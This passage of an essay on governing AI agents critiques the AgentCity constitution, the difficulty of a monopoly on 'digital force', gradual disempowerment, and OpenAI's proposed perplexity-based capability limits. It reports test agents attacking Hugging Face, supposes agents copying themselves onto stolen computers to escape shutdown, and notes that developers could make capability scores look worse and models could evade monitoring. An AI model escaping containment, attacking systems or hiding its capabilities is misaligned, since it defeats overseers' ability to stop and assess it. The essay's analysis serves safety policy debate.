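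Ruan and Zhang claim that if each agent serves its owner, and most owners act in good faith, the agents as a group will serve humanity. The paper mills' cartel is a counterexample, since a perfectly loyal agent for each mill would still help overcharge the customers. In AgentCity the voters are producers, and none of the four automatic checks on a new rule tests for harm to outsiders, so the founders would have to forbid such harm in the constitution.

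The protection against bribery is also weaker than it looks. Suppose a project is worth 100 and has five judges, each putting up 20 as a guarantee of honesty. A briber needs four of them. Ruan and Zhang calculate that this would cost 80 per cent of the project's value and conclude that bribery would be irrational, but a briber who could take the whole 100 would still profit. And if the judges expected to lose their guarantees only half the time, four of them might accept little more than 40 in total. The design relies on four "clerk" agents to register members, run debates, brief the voters and turn decisions into code. Ruan and Zhang assume that these clerks are honest, but a dishonest one could undo much of the separation of powers.

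Hardly any of this is supported by evidence yet. By April 2026 Ruan and Zhang had run only a pilot with five agents and mock contracts. Their planned experiment would have 200 agents work through ten stages of a project. They predict that the agents will complete more than 80 per cent of the stages under the full system and fewer than 40 per cent without rules. A program will stand in for the human judges, so even a clear success would not show how well people would judge. Other experiments give more support to enforcement by software than to legislation by agents. Automatic fines greatly reduced collusion between AI-run firms, while Rehm's fishing agents gained little, if anything, from making their own laws.

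Ruan also has a stake in the answer. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan 2026) sets out a larger plan in which agents put up a digital token linked to NetX, the foundation where he works. The foundation would probably gain if others adopted its constitution.

### Controlling digital force

Each of these designs assumes that somebody can stop an agent that refuses to obey. North, Wallis and Weingast put control of violence before property and contract. They had soldiers and warships in mind, but an agent can steal money or shut down a hospital's computers without a weapon. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so nobody can assume that containment will work.

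A monopoly on digital force is harder to establish than a monopoly on armies. A government can count a rival's ships, but anyone who has a harmful program can copy it in seconds. Victims may not know who attacked them, which weakens the threat of retaliation that self-enforcing rules depend on. Governments also cannot ban the skill of finding software flaws, because defenders need it to fix those flaws. Private companies build the most capable agents, so governments depend on them somewhat as medieval English kings depended on towns for most of their ships.

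Governments do have one advantage because agents run on chips that need buildings and electricity, and police can enter a data centre and turn off the power. Physical control of computers may therefore be the closest thing to a monopoly of digital force, but it works only if the authorities know where an agent is running. Tomašev and colleagues point out that stopping a group of agents requires tracking every task they have passed on to others, and they doubt that anyone can guarantee to contain even one agent. If an agent has copied itself onto stolen computers in several countries, no single police force can reach every copy.

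A state that could switch off any computer would have a severe commitment problem, because it would struggle to convince people that it wouldn't use this power to shut down an opposition newspaper. *Distributional AGI Safety* recommends several independent overseers. They could follow Buchanan and Tullock's advice to use stricter voting rules for decisions that can do more harm. For example, one overseer might be able to stop an agent for an hour, but a longer shutdown would need the consent of the other overseers and a court.

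### Rulers who need fewer people

Even a state that controlled every agent might stop serving its citizens. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they needed people to function. Governments needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies needed workers and customers. If AI gradually takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve people. Each step may look like an ordinary cost saving, so this could happen without a coup or a rebellion by machines.

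Olson's stationary bandit collected 25 sacks of grain a year from his peasants. If machines could farm the same land and bring him 60, he would gain 35 sacks a year by evicting the peasants, and they could no longer threaten him by refusing to work.

Automation could also remove a check inside the state. A ruler who wants to imprison his opponents needs thousands of officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. Software that replaced them would refuse only if someone had designed it to, and the ruler might control the designers.

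In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Roger Myerson (2026) fears a similar concentration of power. He distinguishes networkers, who could work from home during the pandemic, from caretakers, who had to be physically present. Motors and electricity replaced muscles and created many jobs for people who handle information, and Myerson thinks the growth of this educated middle class may have helped democracy to spread. But AI can replace networkers, so a few people could direct very large organisations. He wants to strengthen the local foundations of political institutions, and suggests taxing AI to subsidise human education.

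One reply to Myerson is that cheap administration helps small organisations too, since one person with good agents might run a business that once needed fifty employees. Tomašev and colleagues expect cheap, specialised agents to do most tasks, because using the most powerful models for those tasks would be needlessly expensive. That could leave room for many suppliers. Power may still become concentrated if a few companies own the computers that run all these agents.

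One reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that people can keep rights after they stop being useful. Retired people receive pensions, for example, but they also vote, and workers support pensions partly because they expect to need them. Norway is a better example. Its government has earned a great deal from oil, which makes a state less dependent on taxpayers, without becoming a dictatorship. However, Norway's constitution was already a century and a half old when the country found the oil. This suggests that people should secure their control over governments and AI companies while both still need them.

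A more hopeful reply is that loyal AI agents could help citizens follow what their government does and organise against abuses. This would make joint resistance easier, and in Weingast's model joint resistance restrains a ruler. It would work only if citizens' agents were about as capable as the government's and the government could not switch them off.

### Rivals propose their own limits

The companies that build the most capable systems have begun to suggest rules for themselves. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) notes that Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit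 should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already published the company's figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him as accepting that publishing them would help competitors but considering shared safety measures more urgent.

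The companies are in much the same position as Ann and Ben when they considered a rule against raiding. Each might accept a limit that bound everyone, but a company that stops alone falls behind. OpenAI says that pausing its most advanced training in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Unlike Ann and Ben, the companies disagree about what would count as a breach.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but found three faults in perplexity as a measure. First, it reflects only the stage in which a model learns from text and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives his example.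 OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored lower on Anthropic's index of general ability (137 against 149), so a limit on perplexity would have stopped the less capable model first.

Kaplan also objects that a developer could easily make its score look worse without weakening the model. A limit on the first stage of training would also push companies to spend more on the second stage, which he considers more likely to produce AI that acts against people's intentions.

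The limit might still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied models that anyone can download. At a given perplexity, their abilities grew about 52 per cent as fast as those of the best such models, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent. If this also holds for the leading companies, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. But these models were built without a limit, and companies that faced one would put more effort into whatever it didn't cover.

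Even honest companies could get different scores for equally good models. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and smaller pieces are easier to predict. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, each with a total error of 700 on a logarithmic scale. One divides the page into 700 tokens and scores 1.0 per token, while the other divides it into 1,000 and scores 0.7. If the limit were 0.8, with lower scores forbidden, only the second model would break it. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would put Anthropic's models closer to any limit. Measuring the error per letter would solve this particular problem.

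Knight warned that players who change the rules will each push for the version that favours them. Kaplan's objections are sound, though they may suit Anthropic. A rule among rivals lasts only if they can detect breaches, and they cannot detect them using a score that each company can alter at will. Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Several measures are harder to manipulate than one, but they give rivals more to argue about, and someone independent would have to run the tests.

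An agreement among competitors to limit dangerous AI could protect people outside the industry, as the two towns' inspections protected the village downstream. But an agreement to hold back a product also resembles the cartels that Eucken and Böhm opposed. Competition authorities could allow agreements on safety limits while still forbidding agreements on prices or customers. A government could also send inspectors and bind companies within its territory that refuse to sign, but it would depend heavily on those companies for the knowledge it needed to set the limits.
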